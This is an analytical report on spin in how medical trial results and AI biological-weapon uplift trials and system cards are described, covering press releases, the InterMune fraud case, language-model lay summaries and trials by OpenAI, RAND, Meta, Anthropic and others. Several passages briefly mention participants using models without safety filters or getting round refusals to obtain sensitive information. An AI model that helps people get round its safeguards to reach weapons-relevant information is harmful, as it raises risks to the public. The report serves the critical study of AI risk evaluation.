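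Journalists therefore added little spin of their own, but they also failed to catch it. All 19 spun releases led to a spun story.

Yavchitz and colleagues judged press releases against the trial's results, so a release could count as spun even if it accurately repeated a misleading abstract. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) instead counted the exaggeration that releases added to the journal article. They compared 462 releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the corresponding articles and with 668 news stories. They looked for more direct advice than the article gave, stronger causal claims about correlations, and claims about people based on studies of animals, cells or simulations.

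| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Claims about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

University press offices thus seem to have added more spin than the 17% in the earlier study suggests, but the two figures measure different things. Sumner and colleagues graded causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "might increase", "can increase" and "increases" are separate steps, so a small change of wording could count as exaggeration. Their causal analysis also left out experiments such as randomized trials, which can support a causal claim.

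Neither study proves that press releases cause exaggerated news. A journalist who had read only the journal article might have overstated the same finding in the same way. But reporters rely heavily on press releases, so the wording probably has some effect. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the scientists, who usually help draft a university's release and approve it.

There is only weak evidence that exaggeration in a press release makes news coverage more likely. Among releases with exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others. The gap was also about 7 percentage points for the other two types of exaggeration. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the upper ends of the confidence intervals were between 21 and 27 points, so exaggeration may still help. Caveats did not appear to put journalists off. Releases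 that qualified a causal claim got coverage 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those that did not, with a confidence interval for the difference from about zero to 35 points. Sumner and colleagues point out that press officers may have added caveats mainly when they were already confident of coverage.

### The InterMune press release

A university's press release usually comes with a published article that reporters can look up, but a company can announce its results before any article exists. The American drug company InterMune did so on 28 August 2002, and the announcement led to a criminal conviction.

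InterMune sold Actimmune (interferon gamma-1b), which the FDA had approved for two rare childhood diseases. The company wanted to sell it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, at about $50,000 per patient per year, but its trial failed. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2013) describes what happened next from the prosecution's side.

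The primary outcome was how long patients survived without their lungs getting worse. The trial also had ten secondary outcomes, and the drug had no statistically significant effect on any of them. Survival was seventh on that list, partly because the planners expected too few deaths for a reliable analysis. InterMune's chief statistician, Michael Crager, then analyzed survival among patients with better lung function. The chief executive, Scott Harkonen, asked for two more analyses, first with the patients divided into mild, moderate and severe cases, then with the mild and moderate cases combined.

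| Outcome | Planned before the results? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without worsening lungs (primary) | Yes | 0.52 |
| Survival, all patients | Yes | 0.084 |
| Survival, patients with better lung function | No | 0.024 |
| Survival, mild and moderate cases | No | 0.004 |

In the last subgroup analysis, 6 of 126 patients on Actimmune had died, compared with 21 of 128 on placebo. Among the remaining patients, who had severe disease, the death rate was higher on Actimmune. Such a reversal should make a reader suspicious, because the overall result is fixed and choosing a subgroup to make the drug look better also makes it look worse in the other patients.

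The p-value of 0.004 was also the best of several attempts. Thomas Fleming, a biostatistician who chaired the trial's monitoring committee, told the jury that with a p-value, as with a marksman's hit, it matters how many shots were taken.

The headline of the press release was "InterMune Announces Phase III Data Demonstrating Survival Benefit of Actimmune in IPF", and below it was the claim "Reduces Mortality by 70% in Patients with Mild to Moderate Disease". The text reported that the primary outcome was non-significant, but it described the survival result for all patients as a "strong positive trend" and included a forecast of peak sales of $400 million to $500 million a year. Harkonen, who controlled the wording, left out that all ten secondary outcomes had failed and that InterMune had chosen the subgroup after seeing the data.

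Crager had suggested that the survival data would be better used to plan a new trial with survival as the primary outcome. InterMune later paid for one, in 826 patients with mild to moderate disease. King, Albera and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of interferon gamma-1b on survival in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report that it stopped early, after 15% of patients on the drug and 13% on placebo had died. The hazard ratio was 1.15 (confidence interval 0.77 to 1.71). They write that the drug "did not improve survival", which is slightly too strong, because the interval allows a death rate up to 23% lower on the drug, though it rules out a reduction of 70%.

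### Fraud or scientific opinion?

In 2009, a jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud but acquitted him of misbranding the drug. The judge gave him three years' probation, including six months confined to his home, and a $20,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Former InterMune CEO Sentenced for False & Misleading Statements*. InterMune had already agreed in 2006 to pay nearly $37 million over its marketing of Actimmune.

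An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2013, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December (Walsh, *Harkonen's Supreme Court Petition Denied*, 2013). President Trump pardoned Harkonen in January 2021. The White House (2021) described the offence as fraud "based on a misleading caption in a press release", which leaves out most of the prosecution's case. Two years later, a Delaware judge ruled that the pardon did not erase the conviction, so Harkonen could not recover his defence costs from InterMune and its insurer (Mealey's, *Presidential Pardon Doesn't Erase Drug Exec Harkonen's Wire Fraud Conviction*, 2023).

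Harkonen's supporters believed that prosecutors had punished a scientific opinion. The lawyer Nathan Schachtman, who co-wrote a brief for Harkonen, argues on his website, Schachtman Law, that the government had conceded that the release's data and p-values were accurate. Only an inference from a subgroup was left in dispute, and Schachtman thinks earlier trials and knowledge of how the drug works made it reasonable. PhRMA, the drug industry's American trade association, argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected Harkonen's view, according to the Pink Sheet's *PhRMA Offers "No Reasonable Expert" Standard For Addressing Fraud Charges*.

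In *Criminal Hype*, Grens quotes the biostatistician Steven Goodman, who worried that if prosecutors applied such a rule to scientists, "a sizable proportion of them might be in jail today". He has a point about how common spin is, since most counts find it in more than half of the abstracts of failed trials.

But spin can be unintentional, and to convict Harkonen of fraud, prosecutors had to prove that he meant to deceive. Patti Zettler argues in Stanford Law School's *U.S. v. Harkonen* (2013) that they had evidence most scientists would never generate. According to testimony, Harkonen said that the company would "cut that data and slice it" until it got the results it wanted. He kept the draft from staff with clinical or statistical training. An FDA official had told him that nobody could attach a meaningful p-value to the survival data because the trial had failed on its primary outcome.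 Unlike a researcher arguing with colleagues, he was also a chief executive telling investors about future sales.

Harkonen called no medical or statistical expert at trial to dispute the prosecution's witnesses. His lawyers submitted supportive declarations from experts at sentencing, but the appeals court refused to use evidence the jury had not considered to overturn the verdict.

The critics have a stronger case against one part of the reasoning, the trial judge's holding that jurors could find the headline "objectively untrue" because the planned survival analysis had missed statistical significance. A p-value of 0.084 makes the word "demonstrating" unjustified, but it does not show that there was no survival benefit. The omissions are a sounder basis for the verdict, because readers who knew that the subgroup came from a third pass through the data could have discounted its p-value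 of 0.004. The judge accepted that companies may put a "positive spin" on a trial if they do so with "candor and disclosure", so the case offers little protection against ordinary spin.

### Infographics

Many journals now publish an infographic, a one-page visual summary of a trial, which some doctors and patients read instead of the article. *Do infographics 'spin' the findings of health and medical research?* (Muller, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compared the infographic, abstract and full text for 119 trials with a non-significant primary outcome, drawn from 40 highly ranked journals.

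| Where the spin was | Infographic | Abstract | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 33% | 26% | 26% |
| Results | 26% | 14% | 8% |
| Conclusion | 20% | 24% | 26% |

*The last two rows leave out documents without that section, including 37 infographics that had no conclusion.*

The difference was clearest in the results section, where the odds of spin were 4.3 times as high in infographics as in full texts (1.9 to 9.5). A designer has room for only a few numbers and may pick a significant secondary outcome. Infographics often had a chart in which the new treatment looked better, without mentioning that the difference was non-significant.

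Muller and colleagues conclude that the prevalence of spin anywhere in the document is "not higher" in infographics than in abstracts. But their odds ratio is 1.4, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.4, so they mistakenly treat a non-significant result as showing no difference. Their analysis also treated the infographics and abstracts as separate samples, although each pair described the same trial. The paper's figures imply that spin appeared in both documents for 28 trials, only in the infographic for 11, and only in the abstract for 3. A test that accounts for the pairing (McNemar's exact test) gives p = 0.057, which is weak evidence that spin is more common in infographics.

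In the same data, spin appeared in the infographic for 28 of the 31 trials with a spun abstract (90%), compared with 11 of the other 88 (12.5%). A different team, studying trials published about a decade earlier, found similar percentages for press releases (93% and 17%). An editor who removed spin from an abstract might therefore also keep it out of what others write from that abstract, but both studies are observational and neither tested this.

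### Lay summaries by language models

A lay summary can pass on spin in the same way, and its readers are less able to notice it. The writer has to replace technical terms and usually drops the figures readers would need to check the claim, such as confidence intervals. Anyone can now ask a language model to write a lay summary, so it matters whether the model corrects the spin in an abstract or only simplifies the wording.

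Yun and colleagues first measured how much spin swayed the models themselves. They gave 22 models the cancer abstracts from SPIIN and asked the same question about the treatment's benefit. On average, the models' ratings out of 10 were 3.38 points higher with spin than without it. The difference among clinicians had been 0.71 points, and all 22 models exceeded it.

Even the models that scored above 80% on detecting spin were swayed by it more than the clinicians were. The best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 97% of the abstracts correctly.

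Part of the effect is reasonable, because the two versions of a summary present different information. In one pair, about a test for precancerous changes in the cervix, GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 with spin and 3 without. The spun version stressed a subgroup in which the new method found more disease (14.4% against 11.4%), while the rewritten version gave the non-significant result for all the women (21.8% against 19.9%). Any reader might rate the benefit higher after reading the spun version. But the clinicians read the same material, so this doesn't explain why the models reacted so much more strongly than they did.

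Yun and colleagues then had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts for a reader aged about ten, and asked three models to rate the treatment from these summaries alone. Their ratings were 2.5, 3.6 and 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract. These gaps are close to those for the original abstracts, so the simplified versions kept the spin. The experiment could not show whether simplifying the abstracts made the spin worse.

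Only models rated the summaries, which is a serious gap. The size of the effect depended more on which model rated the summary than on which model wrote it, and all three raters were more easily swayed than clinicians were. Patients might react less than the models did, or more, since spin in news stories moved patients by about two points.

Better instructions helped with the ratings:

| What the model was told | Cancer abstracts | Abstracts from other fields |
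|---|---|---|
| Nothing about spin | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Its own earlier verdict on whether the abstract had spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| The correct answer on whether the abstract had spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |

*Average increase in the rated benefit with spin, in points out of 10.*

The most practical method was to have the model check for spin and then rate the treatment in one prompt. This cut the difference to 1.14 points for the cancer abstracts, lower than when the model was given the correct answer, but it worked less well for the 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o had written the versions of those 150 abstracts without spin and may have left some in, which would make all the differences measured on them smaller.

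Yun and colleagues tested these instructions only on ratings, so it is unclear whether the instructions would produce lay summaries with less spin. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A fair test of a current model would measure the spin in its summaries as well as its ability to detect spin, because the older models could often detect spin without keeping it out of their summaries.

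## What have trials of AI uplift found, and how were the results described?

An AI developer that tests whether its model could help someone make a weapon has reason to hope the test finds no effect, just as a drug company has reason to hope a trial finds no side effects. Since 2024, developers and independent researchers have run such tests as randomized experiments, called uplift trials.

### How an uplift trial works

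In an uplift trial, researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups. Both groups get the same task and can use the internet, but only one group also gets the AI model. The task is usually to write a plan, or to answer questions about the steps in making a weapon. Experts score the answers without knowing who had the model, and the uplift is the difference between the groups' scores.

The internet-only group is essential because much dangerous information is already online, and a model that only repeats it adds little. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues for judging a model's usefulness against "the most easily accessible alternative".

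The choice of participants also affects the result. Novices may be unable to tell good advice from bad, whereas experts ask better questions but have less to learn. Researchers often use a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might bypass the safeguards.

Even a well-run trial covers only part of the risk. Most trials test what people can write, and it takes much more to turn a good plan into a working weapon. The volunteers have hours or days, while an attacker could take months and work with others. Volunteers also know whether they have a model, which may affect how hard they try. Results are usually averages, although the danger may come from a few unusually capable people. Results also go out of date quickly. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, developers launched four new leading models during one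 eight-week trial.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

The first large uplift trial tested GPT-4, which is now long out of date. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes how 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students each spent up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. Half of the biologists and half of the students used only the internet, and the rest also used GPT-4, making four groups of 25. Gryphon Scientific, an outside firm, wrote the tasks and scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and how hard they found the tasks.

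Accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among the experts and 0.41 points higher among the students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests. The experts' larger gains may have had little to do with their expertise, because they used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

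At the top of its report, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and added that the uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive". The second statement is fair, but the first is too strong, because "at most" should refer to the largest effect the data allow, and OpenAI based it on the estimates alone.

The summary's word "mild" is as vague as "well tolerated" in a drug trial. OpenAI had not settled how big an uplift would matter, and said it was unsure how meaningful the increases were. The summary also left out two points. In an appendix, OpenAI counted how often experts scored at least 7 or at least 8, and called GPT-4's effect on those totals "moderately large", though not statistically significant. In the discussion, it concluded that the research version of GPT-4 may improve experts' access to information about biological threats.

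### The correction and the footnote

OpenAI tested every measure on every task, separately for experts and students. Five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant make 50 tests, so a few would probably look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. If each of *m* tests has a false-positive rate of 0.05/*m*, the chance of even one false positive is at most

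*m* × (0.05/*m*) = 0.05

With 50 tests, a p-value would have to be below 0.001 to count as significant.

The correction makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people per group, one test at the usual threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. At a threshold of 0.001, the gain has to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects.

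The correction can also hide a consistent pattern. Suppose people with a model do better on five tasks, each with a p-value of 0.03. None of the results meets the corrected threshold of 0.01. But if people's scores on different tasks are moderately correlated (0.5), a single test of their total scores gives a p-value of about 0.008.

Something like this may have happened in OpenAI's trial. In footnote C, OpenAI wrote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, because it wouldn't have had to correct for multiple comparisons. It gave no p-value and didn't make clear whether it meant the experts, the students or both. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement. A result that barely passes such a test at 0.05 has a p-value near 0.10 on the two-sided test usual in medicine.

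If the footnote refers to the experts and their result was only just significant, the 95% confidence interval for their gain would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points out of ten. Few people would call a gain at the top of that range mild.

OpenAI could have avoided the problem by naming total accuracy as its primary outcome in advance. It could then have tested that measure once, without a correction. Its report lists five measures without ranking them, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI always meant total accuracy to be the main question or chose it after seeing the data.

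### Was GPT-4 more dangerous than OpenAI said?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was inappropriate and had led OpenAI to understate the risk, probably by accident. In his view, the trial was about whether a model makes people more accurate, which needs only one test. He is right, because correcting for 50 tests makes sense for finding out which tasks GPT-4 helps with, but not for finding out whether it helps at all. He is also right that a non-significant result from groups of 25 cannot show there is no effect.

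Some of his own claims go beyond the data, however. Marcus wrote that on one reading, experts with GPT-4 were "four times more likely to succeed" on one task, called formulation. Success meant scoring at least 8 out of 10, which 4 of 25 experts managed with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it. The difference is 12 percentage points, and its approximate 95% interval is

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84/25 + 0.04 × 0.96/25) = 0.12 ± 0.16

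or about −4 to +28 points. The ratio of four is even less certain, with an interval from about 0.5 to 33. If one fewer expert had succeeded with GPT-4 and one more without it, the score would have been 3 to 2.

Formulation was also only one of five tasks, and Marcus singled it out after seeing the results. He called for a larger trial with a single test registered in advance, which would be a better basis for the claim. OpenAI's appendix has a fairer test of the same idea, which adds up the experts' high scores across all five tasks, but that result was not significant either.

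Marcus also noted that GPT-4 appeared to help experts on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But unlike coin flips, the five results were not independent, because the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger biologists, its results would have been higher on every task. If results on the tasks were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 1 in 2.

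The trial is weak evidence that GPT-4 helped experts find information. The phrase "at most a mild uplift" understates that evidence, and "four times more likely" greatly overstates it.

OpenAI deserves credit for discussing these problems. It pointed out that standard statistical methods are designed mainly to avoid false positives, whereas in tests of dangerous models "false negatives are potentially much more costly". It also had a good reason to keep the trial small, since this limited how many people learned about biological threats.

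Later accounts repeated the summary more often than the caveats. A Bloomberg story quoted by Marcus said that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk of helping people create biological threats, although the trial had measured written answers rather than risk. More than two years later, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still described the result as "at most a mild, non-significant uplift".

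### "No significant uplift" at RAND and Meta

RAND, a research organisation with no AI model to sell, made a stronger claim from a smaller trial. It asked teams of three to plan a biological attack in a given scenario, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Matthew Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the trial had 15 teams and found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. RAND concluded that large language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh considers this a possible overstatement because the trial tested only planning. Fifteen teams are also too few to rule out an important effect on planning.

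One team with a lot of experience with language models scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. RAND took this to mean that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had access to a chatbot. It could also mean that the other teams didn't know how to use their chatbots well, since RAND added the experienced team after seeing others struggle with the safety features.

Meta ran a similar trial for Llama 3. Teams of two, with either no formal training or moderate relevant experience, spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. The teams with Llama 3 could also use it to search the web and a library of scientific papers, and to run code. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported "no significant uplift in performance" and, after consulting weapons experts, judged the risk of releasing the models to be low.

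Like "not significant" in a drug trial, "no significant uplift" could describe either a negligible effect or an inconclusive trial. Meta added that the result held when it analysed the two model sizes, or chemical and biological scenarios, separately. This adds little reassurance, because each of those comparisons involves fewer teams, which makes a non-significant result even easier to get.

Meta also released Llama 3 for anyone to download, which makes a false negative more serious. METR argues that if a later trial finds more uplift than expected, a developer can still tighten safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers. It cannot do that with copies people have already downloaded.

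### Claude Opus 4: under the limit, but too close to call

Anthropic reported a borderline result more cautiously. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans, and the average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4.

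Anthropic judged that scores up to 2.8 times those of the internet group would keep the risk acceptable, and that scores 5 or more times as high would add significant risk. The ratio was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, and Anthropic could have announced that it had passed. Instead, Anthropic wrote that the result was so close that the company was "unable to rule out" ASL-3, the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. It then applied those safeguards, a step it called "precautionary and provisional," as quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief scientist also said the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists.

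The data justify this caution. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points around the averages for Opus 4 and the internet group but doesn't say what kind of margin it is. With nine people per group, the interval for the ratio would run from about 1.7 to 3.7 if the margins are standard deviations, or from 1.4 to 4.4 if they are 95% intervals. Both ranges include 2.8. Anthropic's conclusion that Sonnet 4 was below the bar is also less secure than it looks, because its interval reaches 3.0 if the margins are 95% intervals.

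The upper threshold also had a flaw, in that no model could have reached it in this trial. It required 5 times the internet group's score, but that group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high.

Such trials were rare at the time. In a July 2025 tally of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute credited only Anthropic with one.

### 153 novices in a real laboratory

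The most informative trial so far tested hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions trying to master five laboratory tasks without a teacher. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

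The primary outcome that Hong and colleagues registered in advance was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which together model the work of producing a virus. The scientists who checked the results did not know who had used AI. The table also draws on Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for the public.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio or test result |
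|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), p = 0.76 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25, p = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 80% | 63% | 1.28, p = 0.025 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | Not significant |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | Not significant |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | Not significant |
| Typical task, from a model fitted afterwards | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

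*The p-values are one-sided. A two-sided test would roughly double the two for cell culture.*

The primary result depends on the nine people who succeeded, four with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues had expected far more successes. They acknowledge that the trial was underpowered, estimating that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They conclude in the abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". The abstract gives the primary result first, with its figures, and labels the later modelling as post hoc. This is better reporting than the studies of spin found in most failed drug trials, but both parts of the conclusion have problems.

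Whether the first half is justified depends on what "substantially" means. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, an increase of about 22 percentage points, or 2.1 times. The interval for the difference runs from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher, which excludes a gain of 22 points. But the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, so a doubling is still possible. The difference and the ratio lead to different conclusions because so few people succeeded in either group.

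The ratio is arguably more important for judging the danger, since doubling a small number of capable people could still matter. In the companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 result excludes a fivefold uplift for novices using the models of that time.

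The "modest performance benefit" in the second half comes from secondary outcomes and the model fitted afterwards. A strict rater using the 2010 definition could count it as spin, because it highlights an effect when the primary outcome was non-significant. The clearest result, for cell culture, was one of four secondary outcomes and reached significance only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The evidence still suggests some benefit, with a probability of about 86% under the fitted model, but the model's interval includes the possibility of no benefit.

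Each half of the sentence would please a different audience. "Did not substantially increase" is reassuring about AI models, which would suit the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers that helped fund the trial. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The "modest performance benefit" would help anyone arguing for more research on the risk.

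Active Site's public summary makes stronger claims than the paper. It describes a "positive trend" because the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps. The results for these steps are not independent, since the same people attempted all the tasks and only those who completed one step could go on to the next. Active Site also gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the uplift straight after the primary result, but that range comes from the model fitted afterwards, and the primary result's own interval is much wider. Active Site does explain that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

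Others have treated the result as showing no uplift. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tries to explain why the models "failed to uplift" the participants, although the trial did not establish that they had failed. Its findings are still useful. Rodriguez and colleagues reread the chat logs and notebooks for the cloning task, part of which people could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and that the models had often given bad advice. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but 21% of the original 56.

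A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues identified, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. The 2025 result gives little reassurance about current models.

### When the summary exaggerates the danger

Researchers can also overstate uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 57 novices tried to solve difficult biology problems on a computer. Some had only the internet, and others also had several leading AI models. The AI users did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. On the eighth, everyone had received the key scientific paper, and the two groups had similar scores.

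The abstract states that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. This is still a large improvement, and the interval is well above 1. The abstract leaves out the two percentages, so readers can't see that novices with AI still got most answers wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the claim that they were 4.16 times more accurate.

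A second claim in the abstract is harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the body of the paper, the same 89.6% gave "no indication of difficulty". Participants who didn't mention difficulty haven't reported having little, just as a lack of complaints about a drug doesn't show that it is safe.

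The web page for the paper by Zhang and colleagues adds that AI helps novices outperform "even experts". Novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also tried.

The large effect here is compatible with the laboratory trial's result, even though participants in both used models from about the same time. Answering a hard question takes different skills from keeping cells alive for weeks, and the laboratory result was too imprecise to exclude a moderate benefit.

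### Deciding in advance what counts

Researchers at Amazon tried to define what would count as a worrying uplift before they collected any data. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group wrote a plan from scratch with an unreleased model, and another did so with only the internet. A third group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day.

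Gupta and colleagues counted a result as "material uplift" only if some measure of plan quality rose by at least 10% of its scale and the rise was significant after a Bonferroni correction. Both conditions had to hold for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met the standard. Amazon then changed the model, tested it again and reported that it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

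Setting a minimum effect in advance is an improvement on the GPT-4 trial. But the rule makes "no material uplift" the default, because a real effect has to meet every criterion and the correction makes significance hard to reach. OpenAI recommended the reverse when it warned about false negatives. To show that uplift was below 10% of the scale, Amazon would have needed confidence intervals entirely below that level.

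The test of revised plans has the opposite bias. It compares each person's second plan with their first, and nobody revised a plan without the model. People usually improve a draft when they get another day, so some of the apparent uplift may have come from the extra time.

The abstract also plays down one result by stating that model-assisted plans "sometimes" earned expert-level ratings for the quality of instruction. The share that did was 19% for biological plans and 26% for nuclear ones, but 68% for radiological and 69% for chemical plans. Gupta and colleagues also write that OpenAI's 2024 trial lacked control groups and randomization, but it had both.

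Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial with 20 novices that compared the developer's new model, Beam, with a rival, Kimi K3. The difference was not significant, and the company concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift". Twenty people are too few to show that the models were equally helpful. More importantly, the trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift. The difference between the models would have been zero even if both had doubled the novices' scores.

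## Do AI developers' system cards show the same patterns as spun abstracts?

Some system cards do show the same patterns, although the evidence is thinner than for trial abstracts. Spin is harder to identify in a card, partly because there is no single main result to compare with the conclusion. Developers run many tests on a new model, often sets of questions that a computer marks. In June 2025, Epoch AI found that such question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The developer judges from all the results whether the model has reached a risk threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back.

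### From test scores to a verdict

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example because it includes most of the numbers. OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can do all the engineering without human help.

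OpenAI can't test for either ability directly, so it tests skills that it thinks an attacker would lack. For High, these are practical laboratory skills, such as working out why an experiment failed. For Critical, they are skills in biological design. OpenAI compares the model's score on each test with a limit it has set, which it calls an "indicative threshold".

| Test | Threshold | OpenAI's limit | Astra's score |
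|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | High | 54% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | High | 80% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | High | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| Packaging of viral shells | Critical | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Effects of changes to a protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
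| Virus evolution (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 |

*Scores on the High tests count refusals as successes. Where OpenAI tested two versions of Astra on a Critical test, the table gives the better result.*

Astra exceeded the limit on three of the four High tests, so OpenAI treated it as High. On the tacit knowledge test, which covers know-how that is hard to find in print, Astra answered only 63.3% of the questions correctly, but it exceeded the 80% limit because OpenAI also counted questions that Astra declined to answer fully. This is the opposite of spin, since OpenAI chose the interpretation that made its product look more dangerous.

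The Critical verdict is harder to justify. Astra scored below the limit on all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it "does not need to be treated as Critical". But OpenAI also wrote that its test scores are a "lower bound" on what a model can do, because better prompting or further training might bring out more. Astra's true capability could therefore be above the limit.

The packaging test used 1,100 sequences, so the 95% confidence interval around Astra's score of 0.53 would run from about 0.48 to 0.57, which excludes the limit of 0.60. Chance is therefore a smaller problem than the limit itself, whose meaning is less clear. OpenAI based its limits for the High tests on how well human experts did. For the Critical tests, it relied largely on expert opinion, including a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the four tests, and gave no human scores. If leading specialists would score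 only 0.40 on the protein test, Astra would already match them while remaining below the limit.

OpenAI also gives no rule for combining the scores, so readers can't tell what it would have concluded if Astra had exceeded one of the four Critical limits.

### The wording of recent verdicts

Anthropic's policy has two similar levels. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic sells its most capable models in two versions. Fable is for general use, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, is for vetted organisations.

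| Model (all 2026) | Verdict | Evidence offered for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | "does not advance the capability frontier" | Comparison with Anthropic's most capable model |
| Claude Sonnet 5, June | Uplift for people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons is "limited", with some uncertainty | Tests, and comparison with more capable Claude models |
| Claude Opus 5, July | "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", but not CB-2 | Not more capable overall than Fable 5 |
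| GPT-6 Astra, September | Treated as High, not Critical | Above three of four limits for High and none of four for Critical |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Has CB-1 capabilities but "falls short of the CB-2 threshold" | Exercises with experts, and automated tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Does not reach CB-2 | Exercises in which no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |

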